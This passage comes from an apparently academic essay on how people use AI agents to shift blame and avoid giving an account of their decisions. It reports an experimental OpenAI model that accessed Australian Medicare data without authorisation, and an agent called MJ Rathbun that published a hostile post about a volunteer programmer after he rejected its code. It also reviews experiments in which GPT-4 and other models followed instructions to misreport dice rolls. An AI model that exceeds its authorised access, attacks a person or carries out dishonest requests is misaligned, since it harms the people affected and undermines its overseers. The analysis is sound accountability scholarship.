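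The ruling also makes a distinction that is hard to apply. A judge may consult the score when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison him. For many defendants these are nearly the same question, because judges imprison people who can't be supervised safely.

The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force. The procedure's finding of no agency laundering therefore still depends on judges being honest about their reasons, as it would if they had consulted a human expert.

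### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The model had been working on a question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, which OpenAI set it during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI says its review has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

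OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, begins with an admission that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes more of the statement, in which the company added that the model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and running without all the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI also said it assigns such questions to train models to find and interpret public information.

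An outsider who read this would know that OpenAI's own model was carrying out OpenAI's task with fewer safeguards than usual. Condition 4 therefore seems to fail, and so does the charge of laundering over the access itself. The company named itself as the source, apologised, and volunteered the unflattering detail about safeguards.

The strongest reply is that OpenAI later described the same events in a way that made its own part look smaller. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to the opening statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Unlike "not authorised", which concerns what Australia had permitted, "not directed" concerns what OpenAI had ordered, and few people suspected the company of ordering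 a break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also told the committee that agents can be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here".

The access may well have been an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it. But letting an experimental model with reduced safeguards work on live websites was a deliberate decision, and it was no accident that nobody was in place to notice for two months. Calling the whole episode accidental is like the toy maker blaming an unpredictable learning process.

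OpenAI could probably have known sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use. This allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had this alarm by October and could very likely have had one in June, though it would have taken some resources. In its defence, security experts called the Medicare breach the first of its kind, and it came before the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that made OpenAI search its old records. But the company already knew in June that this model lacked the usual safeguards, which was a reason to watch it more closely.

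So the better verdict on the access is that OpenAI has not laundered its agency, as long as it answers when asked why it ran the model that way. If it says only that the access was accidental, it will have met conditions 4 and 5.

The late notice is a separate matter. OpenAI knew about the breach from mid-August, but Australia did not know until 10 September. Kwon explained that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its staff saw a technical problem to be raised with technical people. He called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. He did not single out any employee, so nobody at the company was put in a moral crumple zone.

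OpenAI's silence for several weeks was a serious failure, but it wasn't laundering, because it did not depend on the agent. OpenAI withheld information, like a chair who abolishes a subject and refuses to discuss it. The effect on Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was much the same as laundering, since it could not ask for an account of a breach it did not know about. A duty to report such breaches would address the silence directly. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome one, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government intends to create one.

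OpenAI also wrote that one way it meant to "take accountability" was to help Australia develop methods for identifying and disclosing such incidents. That work may be useful, but it isn't the kind of account that matters for laundering, because it concerns what governments and companies should do in future and doesn't explain what OpenAI decided in June.

### Who or what the statements blame

The Australian government used stronger language about the agent than OpenAI did. The prime minister's office described "a rogue AI agent" that had infiltrated government websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). "Rogue" suggests that the agent had escaped its owner's control, so Australians who hear it may see the agent as the wrongdoer and OpenAI as another of its victims.

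The government had not brought the agent in, so condition 2 fails and it did not launder its agency by using the word. It is still answerable for its own failings, since its portal let the model through and its staff did not notice. In November it published the 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and accepted all of them. It did not release the review's findings, so outsiders know what it plans to change but can't tell which of its failings led to the plan.

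Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, put the point about responsibility more sharply than either the company or the prime minister's office. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports him as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer "was loaded". By comparing the computer to a gun, he places the fault with whoever handled it carelessly, regardless of the machine's intentions.

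OpenAI's statements about other incidents vary in the same way. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it the week before, but it said in the announcement, quoted by Scientific American, that it did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack. OpenAI's statement was valuable because until then Hugging Face had nobody to question. In the Medicare case, the victim had not even noticed the intrusion.

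OpenAI was less forthcoming about what it calls the "wiki incident", which it discussed publicly only after Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's explanation that the industry did not yet have "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, the usual term for an AI system doing things that the people who run it did not intend. A company doesn't need an industry standard to tell people what its own system did to them, though the lack of one may explain some hesitation about when and how to report. By blaming a missing rule, OpenAI spread the responsibility for its silence across all its competitors.

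Anthropic appeared at the same Australian hearing. Its agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. He assigned no blame because he reported no such breach, but he did tell the committee what the company had done to check. The committee could not verify the search, though it could at least ask how Anthropic had carried it out.

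| Who spoke, and about what | What they said | Where this puts the cause | What a listener should still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare, 28 September | Its models acted in ways they were not authorised to, without the full set of safeguards | The company and its model | Why did the model run without them? |
| Kwon, Medicare, 6 October | The models did what nobody had directed them to do | The model | What had OpenAI done to stop it? |
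| Kwon, Medicare, 6 October | The breach was accidental | Nobody | Which of the decisions behind it were deliberate? |
| Kwon, late notice, 6 October | Staff treated it as a technical situation | The company's staff | Who could have decided otherwise? |
| Kwon, website security, 6 October | Australian organisations should invest more in safeguards | Partly the owners of the websites | Would better security have excused OpenAI's model for trying? |
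| Prime minister's office, Medicare, November | A rogue agent infiltrated the sites | The agent | Who ran it, and how? |
| Burke, Medicare, November | Nobody may plead that they did not know the computer was loaded | Whoever runs the system | What should they have checked? |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | Its models were responsible | The company's models | Who set up the test? |
| OpenAI, "wiki incident" | The industry lacks a clear standard for reporting | The industry | What did OpenAI itself know, and when? |

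None of these speakers blamed a contractor, and OpenAI did not go as far as Air Canada, which in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. The common pattern is milder, as when OpenAI accepts ownership by saying "our models" but then describes what the models did as if that were a full account. The word "misalignment" contributes to this because it refers to a fault in the system, not a choice by the people who trained it. Such a statement can accurately identify whose agent it was but explain little about why the agent was able to do what it did.

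Kwon's advice on website security deserves some sympathy, because he was warning about hostile users of AI as well as accidents, and Australian sites do need protection from them. But the advice came from the company whose model had just got in, and it invites the audience to discuss the sites' security rather than the company's role in the intrusion.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

The volunteer programmer in Schiavi's argument against AI personhood was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI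 Generated Article*, accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code because he did not welcome AI agents.

The agent later published an apology, but its attack stayed online. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's words in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

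The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator already knew what the agent had published and about whom, so the "if" is hard to justify.

For the six days before the operator came forward, this looks like laundering. Anyone who runs an agent in public has a general duty not to let it attack people. This operator gave the agent a name, accounts and a website and left it to speak for itself, which implied that it was fit to do so. Shambaugh and his colleagues saw only the agent, MJ Rathbun. The only apology they received came from the agent, which could not explain why somebody had let it publish without review.

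The operator's defenders can reasonably point to the disclosure that followed. The operator published the agent's instructions, admitted giving it almost no supervision, and quoted embarrassing messages, which is a fuller account than many companies give. Readers could see that the instructions included "Don't stand down" and told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God", and could judge how far the attack followed from them. Staying anonymous is also understandable when people online are angry, and Shambaugh himself declined to publish clues to the operator's identity because he did not want a witch hunt.

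But the operator's account leaves out the decisions that most need explaining. Shambaugh points out that the operator never said why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The instruction not to ask also matters more than the operator seems to think. The agent was reporting back until the operator told it to stop, so the operator had arranged not to know about the post. The evasive housing manager did the same when she bought the list without reasons, although the operator may only have wanted fewer messages. The operator could have stayed anonymous in public and still given Shambaugh a name in private, so that he could ask the questions the account left unanswered. The verdict is that the operator laundered less after coming forward than before, but did not stop entirely.

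All of this assumes that the operator told the truth, which Shambaugh doesn't take for granted. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it and there was no independent agent. His evidence that the agent acted alone includes the pace of the work. The agent's code request, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came faster than a person could have researched them. He also notes that the operator has an interest in playing down their part. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he has set out the evidence on each side.

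The odds matter more for how much the operator is to blame than for whether anyone is. If the agent acted alone, the operator was careless and then gave an incomplete account. If the operator approved the attack, "I did not review the blog post" was a lie, and the operator used the agent as the chair had used the hand-picked committee. If there was no agent, condition 2 fails, and the story about a rogue program is a false attribution to AI.

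An examiner would need the operator's logs to choose between them, and only the operator has those. The operator had also switched the agent between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The remaining evidence is what outsiders recorded, chiefly the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public record would survive.

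## How delegating to a machine changes what people ask for

The operator of MJ Rathbun told the agent not to ask before responding to people, and the evasive housing manager bought a list that didn't include reasons. Both ended up knowing less than they could have, but it is hard to tell from single cases whether working through a machine made them behave worse. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to do a task themselves or have a machine do it.

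Economists first studied delegation to other people. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) among the studies which found that people act more selfishly when they delegate to another person, and that outsiders punish them less for it. Results on whether people ask machines for worse things than they ask of human delegates are mixed. One might expect them to, because a machine has no conscience and they need not worry about what it will think of the request.

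### Reporting dice rolls

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task that researchers have run in hundreds of studies. Participants saw ten dice rolls on a screen, reported them, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

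In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each number, such as "if 1, report 6" | About 75% |
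| A program trained on examples | Chose between three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the three program groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred. Those who chose the program were honest about as often as in the first experiment. The dishonesty cannot be mainly due to cheats preferring programs, because nobody in the first experiment had a choice. The second experiment alone could not have ruled out that explanation.

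The 15% figure needs some care, because Köbis and colleagues counted people who used the dial as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy". The other six positions all counted as some degree of cheating, so somebody who set the dial at random would have had about a 14% chance of looking honest. Random choices would also have put only 14% of people on "maximize profit", though, and the real share was about twice that or more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that more than 84% of those who used the dial cheated, and between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could. The differences between the groups also remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

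Participants may also have thought that cheating was allowed, since the researchers had put "maximize profit" on the dial. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but the researchers were still offering the choice. That possibility makes it harder to say how dishonest the participants felt. The experiment is still realistic in this respect, because a manager whose software has a "maximize savings" setting may also assume that somebody approved it.

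### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues think that people often refrain from cheating because they do not want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Somebody who writes "if 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while somebody who sets a goal can leave the machine to work out that lying is the way to reach it. This gives them plausible deniability, because nothing they said proves that they intended the lie. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead authors, compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with saying "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*.

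People who denied having foreseen what the program would do would often be wrong. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answer was right each time. A participant who chose the set containing only sixes almost certainly expected the result.

Plausible deniability concerns what a person can deny having meant, so it differs from laundering, which concerns the account that other people get. The experiments show that people acquire an excuse, but not whether they would use it, because nobody asked the participants to explain themselves. If asked about the ten sixes, a participant could truthfully say that she set a goal and the program decided how to meet it. Her answer would leave out what she expected the program to do, so an examiner should ask about that as well as about what she told it.

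Deniability does not explain all of the cheating. People who wrote rules for the machine had no deniability, yet about a quarter of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps people feel that a lie is less their own when a machine reports it, even if they wrote the rules the machine followed.

The researchers had also predicted that more people would choose to use the program when it offered examples or a dial, but about half did so whichever kind of control they were offered. If people had been looking for an excuse, the dial should have attracted more of them. Vague controls seem to make people who are already using a machine less careful, but not to attract people who want an excuse. However, each participant saw only one kind of control, so nobody had to choose between a clear one and a vague one, as the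 evasive manager did.

In a supplementary experiment, participants could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine. This resembles what the chair at Cheese State did when she filled a committee with people whose views she knew.

### Instructions in plain language

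People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary sentences rather than with dials, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and also report some rolls themselves. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for people who wrote rules and far below the figure for the dial. Instructions to the chatbot did not ask for cheating significantly more often than instructions to the human.

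The first two experiments don't show that machines corrupt people. They had no human delegate who received instructions through a dial, so they cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the vague goal. A sales director who sets her staff an impossible target and never asks how they met it has the same excuse without a machine. Köbis and colleagues reply that machines allow a wider range of controls than people do, including some that encourage cheating. That seems right, but it makes the design of the controls the main worry.

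The plain-language experiment may have missed a real difference, because each person wrote both instructions and many may have repeated themselves. Independent readers also judged that about 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, compared with the writers' 25%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have been hinting, or not admitting what they wanted. But GPT-4 classified only 26% of the instructions as asking for cheating, and neither the readers nor GPT-4 rated the instructions meant for the chatbot as more dishonest than the others.

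A similar experiment about tax did find a difference, though a small one. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross as a "tax". On average, they wanted the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues point out that a gap of two percentage points would matter to a tax authority. Outside readers again saw no difference between the two sets of instructions. The researchers excluded 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, which left 695.

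In both plain-language experiments, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated said the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they welcomed the agents as cover.

### Whether the agent refuses

Delegating to a machine may increase cheating even if people ask it for the same things they would ask a human for. Köbis and colleagues gave the dice instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and offered the people a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26% and 61%.

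A human agent who refuses a request also lets the delegator know that someone has noticed a problem with it. If the confident housing manager had asked a clerk to write that every case had been examined, the clerk might have asked her who had examined them.

Köbis and colleagues then gave the dishonest dice instructions to four models. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat. The most effective reminder was a sentence at the end of the user's message forbidding the model to misreport dice rolls under any circumstances. With every other reminder, cheating was still the most common response from the three newer models in the dice task. The researchers acknowledge that somebody who wants to cheat is unlikely to add an explicit ban on misreporting.

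These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Newer models are not necessarily more likely to refuse improper requests, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the reminders. An examiner who needs to know whether a firm's agent would carry out an improper request should test that agent with one.

### Sharing money through ChatGPT

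Cheating in the dice task cost the researchers a few cents, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied selfishness towards another participant. They gave each person $10 to divide with a recipient. The person could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of people did so, and those who did gave the recipient significantly less.

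People might give less whenever a few steps separate them from the recipient. To test this, Tontrup and Sprigman gave a control group the same procedure with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT. They conclude that the effect depends on how far people see the AI as an agent that can share responsibility. Participants who assigned more responsibility to ChatGPT were more likely to involve it, even though its only job was to deliver a code.

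Participants decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, so the ones who did may have been less generous to begin with. However, people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT than people who cared mainly about themselves. This would make sense if ChatGPT served as an excuse, because a person who feels no guilt about keeping the money does not need one. But it does not prove that using ChatGPT made anyone less generous, because a normally generous person who had already decided to keep more this time might have turned to ChatGPT for that reason.

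If Tontrup and Sprigman are right, good character offers little protection against this kind of evasion. A manager who worries about tenants may be more tempted to let an agent rank them than one who does not care.

### Handing over a moral choice

In two experiments by Hüholt and Szech, 5,639 participants earned the same whatever they decided, so they had no financial motive. They had to choose between two real donations, either $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, some could hand the decision to another participant and others to an AI, and never learn the outcome.

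In Hüholt and Szech's first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with broader German and American samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Earlier research had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may feel differently when the decision is their own.

They also varied whether the choice was real or hypothetical. Delegation to the AI was higher when the choice was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a person was lower (15.9% compared with 20.7%). One possible reason is that people think they should make the decision themselves if a human is going to make it, but see an AI as a different kind of procedure.

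In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision. They had no grounds for this, because Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about how it worked. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained to imitate participants who made the choice themselves, so its decisions should have resembled another participant's. Among those who delegated to a person, the most common reason was wanting to hand over responsibility, although only about 27 people were in that group.

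The second experiment gives some evidence that people persuade themselves to trust the AI. Participants rated statements about its ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to it gave an average of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave an average of 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the difference probably comes from the situation rather than from prior beliefs. Hüholt and Szech interpret it as self-serving, because people who face a real decision have a reason to think well of something that could make it for them.

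The effect is small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale. But it bears on condition 3. If wanting to hand over a decision makes people think better of the machine, a manager may tell tenants the system is reliable and sincerely believe it without having looked at any evidence. An examiner can't detect this by judging her sincerity, which is a further reason to compare her claims with her evidence.

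Of the participants who found the choice between the charities very difficult, 41% delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This also supports part of Danaher's defence of delegating tragic choices, but the participants lacked the evidence of reliability that he requires.

### Choosing not to see the reasons

The evasive manager could have had reasons listed beside each flat but chose not to. Chan (2026) ran the closest experimental equivalent in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They could look at an AI's prediction of how likely borrowers were to default and, separately, at an explanation of the prediction. About 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% looked at the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

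Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus and others a bonus that depended on the loan being repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* gives the amounts as 50 cents and one dollar. Participants with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the option to see the explanation was presented as a check on fairness. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with arbitrary details, so the participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), used odd and even telephone numbers as the arbitrary details.

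Participants who learned that the AI had marked down women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was the profitable choice. Those who did not look could follow the recommendation and collect the bonus without knowingly discriminating.

Chan's participants went less far than the evasive manager. They declined to read an explanation that an auditor could still have read. She bought a product that did not produce reasons, so the tenants and their lawyers could not see any either. Another experiment would be needed to find out how many people would pay to ensure that no explanation existed. But Chan's result gives examiners a simple check. If a firm's software shows the reasons for a decision on request, the log may show whether anybody requested them, and whether staff on commission did so less often than staff on a fixed salary.

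A second experiment by Chan suggests that low demand for an AI's explanations is not always a sign of bad faith. An AI labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay for an explanation that would show whether the gap was the cause. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now disregard the label if the gap was the cause. But they offered 25.6% less than before. After somebody walked them through the reasoning, they offered 23.7% more.

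That experiment did not involve fairness, so the participants had no guilty motive for undervaluing the explanation. They just did not see how it would help. A manager who turned down the product that came with explanations may have made the same mistake.

### From anonymous participants to organisations

Participants in the dice task could gain 25 cents by lying, and they would never have to answer to anyone they had cheated. Köbis and colleagues cite research that found the task predicts some behaviour elsewhere, including fare-dodging and misconduct at school, which is a reason to take the differences between the groups seriously. The percentages should not be applied to organisations, because nobody knows how they would change with larger sums. Larger gains are more tempting, but they usually carry larger penalties.

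Anonymity could also affect what people ask for, in either direction. A purchasing manager knows that a supplier, an auditor or a judge may ask what she told the agent. That might make her more careful, or it might give her more reason to keep her instructions vague. None of these experiments tested which, because none made participants answer to the people their decisions affected.

The dial also differs from most business goals because the dice had already been rolled, so the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to lie. A manager who tells an agent to cut spending by a tenth usually leaves it several honest ways to do so, and she may not know which it will choose. Setting a goal is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it becomes so if the delegator knew, or could easily have found out, that the agent could not reach the goal honestly.

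In an organisation, the person who sets the goal often does not choose the agent or write its instructions. A director can ask for higher revenue, a manager can buy a product marketed as a way to get it, and an employee can switch it on, without any of them asking for anything improper. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program marketed as pursuing "every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024 over an alleged price-fixing scheme. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues did not involve teams, so they do not show how responsibility spreads in a chain like this.

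There is some weak evidence from real managers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a test in which managers had 20 minutes to find the errors in five documents. The researchers told them that the documents were written by an AI tool, a colleague called Alex, or an "AI team member" called Alex-3. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. But according to MIT's account, the overall differences were not statistically significant, and a large difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees". Those organisations may differ from others in many ways, such as having managers who are more used to trusting AI.

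Köbis and colleagues point out that a dishonest delegator may leave more evidence by working through a machine than through a person. A director who hints to an employee over lunch that the figures should look better can later deny it, and the employee may not remember her exact words. If she types the hint to an agent, the log may preserve it with a date, along with any clearer instruction she deleted before settling on the vague one.

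## Whether people blame the delegator less when a machine did the work

Delegating to a machine gives people an excuse, but the excuse only helps if others accept it. After AirBerlin, Lufthansa's biggest competitor on German domestic routes, went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's passengers noticed a sharp rise in fares. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which had supposedly reacted to higher demand. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) recount in a draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* that this explanation did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's cartel office said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

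The excuse may still have helped, since the passengers might have been angrier with a manager who raised the fares himself. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that people can sometimes shift blame by letting another person decide, and that this is a strong motive for delegating. Feier and colleagues mention later experiments in which delegating shifted blame even when the delegate had no real power, or when the choice to delegate had already ruled out a decent outcome.

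### A wrong answer to a puzzle

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine deflects blame as well as delegating to a person. They gave 149 people at a German university ten picture puzzles to solve in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was a computer program set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers then picked one of the ten answers at random. If it was correct, someone other than the participant who had made the choice received extra money.

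Feier and colleagues measured blame by letting the third participant add up to €4 to the chooser's pay or take up to €4 away. They chose this measure because punishment is more likely than disapproval alone to change how wrongdoers behave, though they admit that people can punish for reasons unrelated to morality. Participants set an amount for each possible case without knowing which one had occurred.

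When the program gave a wrong answer, the chooser received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 when the chooser's own answer was wrong. In the group with human delegates, the amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. All the averages are rewards, so the typical "punishment" was a smaller reward. The significant result compares people who delegated to the program with people who did the work themselves, and the paper reports no direct test of whether a program protects the delegator better than a person does. The extra leniency was about 45 cents for delegating to the program and 10 cents for delegating to a person. The published p-values imply that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five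 if the type of delegate made no difference. Participants also gave about 32 cents more to people who had relied on the program when its answer was right, though this difference was not significant either. Some of the leniency may therefore have been approval of using the program, regardless of the outcome.

The delegators seem to have chosen whichever answers they expected to be better for the third participant, rather than trying to avoid blame. About 56% handed the task to the program and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate.

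### When the person still makes the decision

Many people who use AI at work take its advice and then decide for themselves. Legal scholars have worried that this also shields them from blame. Surden, for example, imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, people will ask why the judge ignored the score, so following it is safer for the judge.

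Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with about 2,800 Americans. They read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants then rated how much they blamed each party.

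Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6 points more. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the officer or both made no significant difference. A second experiment with about 1,400 people found smaller increases that were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference to how much people blamed the judge. Participants blamed the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

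Many respondents thought that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment, and one explained that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this opinion accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, though that extra blame was not significant in the second experiment. Surden's prediction fits people who trust experts better than those who don't. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least.

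Judges may still expect protection from blame that the public does not give them. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges expect people to partly blame the recommendation if something goes wrong. Even if judges are wrong about voters, they could be right about newspapers or their own colleagues, whom the experiments did not include.

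In Ozer's experiments the judge's decision turned out badly but was not selfish. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied people who did something selfish after an adviser had encouraged it. One group of participants chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 with £1.60 going to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some first read advice for or against the selfish option, written by another person or by GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what each kind of decision-maker had read and chosen, and could pay to fine them. Each 4p an evaluator gave up took 12p from the decision-maker.

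| What the selfish person had read | Average fine |
|---|---|
| No advice | 65p |
| Selfish advice from a person | 52p |
| Selfish advice from GPT-4 | 52p |
| Generous advice from a person | 75p |
| Generous advice from GPT-4 | 72p |

Selfish advice reduced the fine by about a fifth, whether a person or an AI had written it. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate difference between the two, so this is fairly good evidence that the source mattered little. But evaluators could not see the text of the advice, and they might have responded differently to a persuasive chatbot than to a bare statement that an AI had recommended something.

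Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. For selfish choices that followed selfish advice, evaluators gave a human adviser 38 points out of 100 and the AI 36. They held people who had followed an AI slightly more responsible, yet did not fine them more. Leib and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and suggest several explanations for the mismatch. Evaluators may not have cared enough to pay for a larger fine, or the two-point gap may have been too small to affect the amount. The question about responsibility also made them think about the adviser, whereas they could fine only the decision-maker.

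Managers also seem to think that an algorithm is less useful than a person for sharing blame. Leib and colleagues cite a study by Aschauer and colleagues (2023) in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. This is more consistent with the small difference in stated responsibility than with the equal fines. It also complicates the idea that organisations adopt AI to escape blame, since a manager who wants only that might do better with a human adviser.

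### How freely the machine seems to act

In the advice experiments, the human always made the final decision. Results vary more when the machine does part of the work, and much seems to depend on how much freedom people think the machine had.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was a person, and the other was either another person or an AI system. The story did not indicate which of them had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 100.

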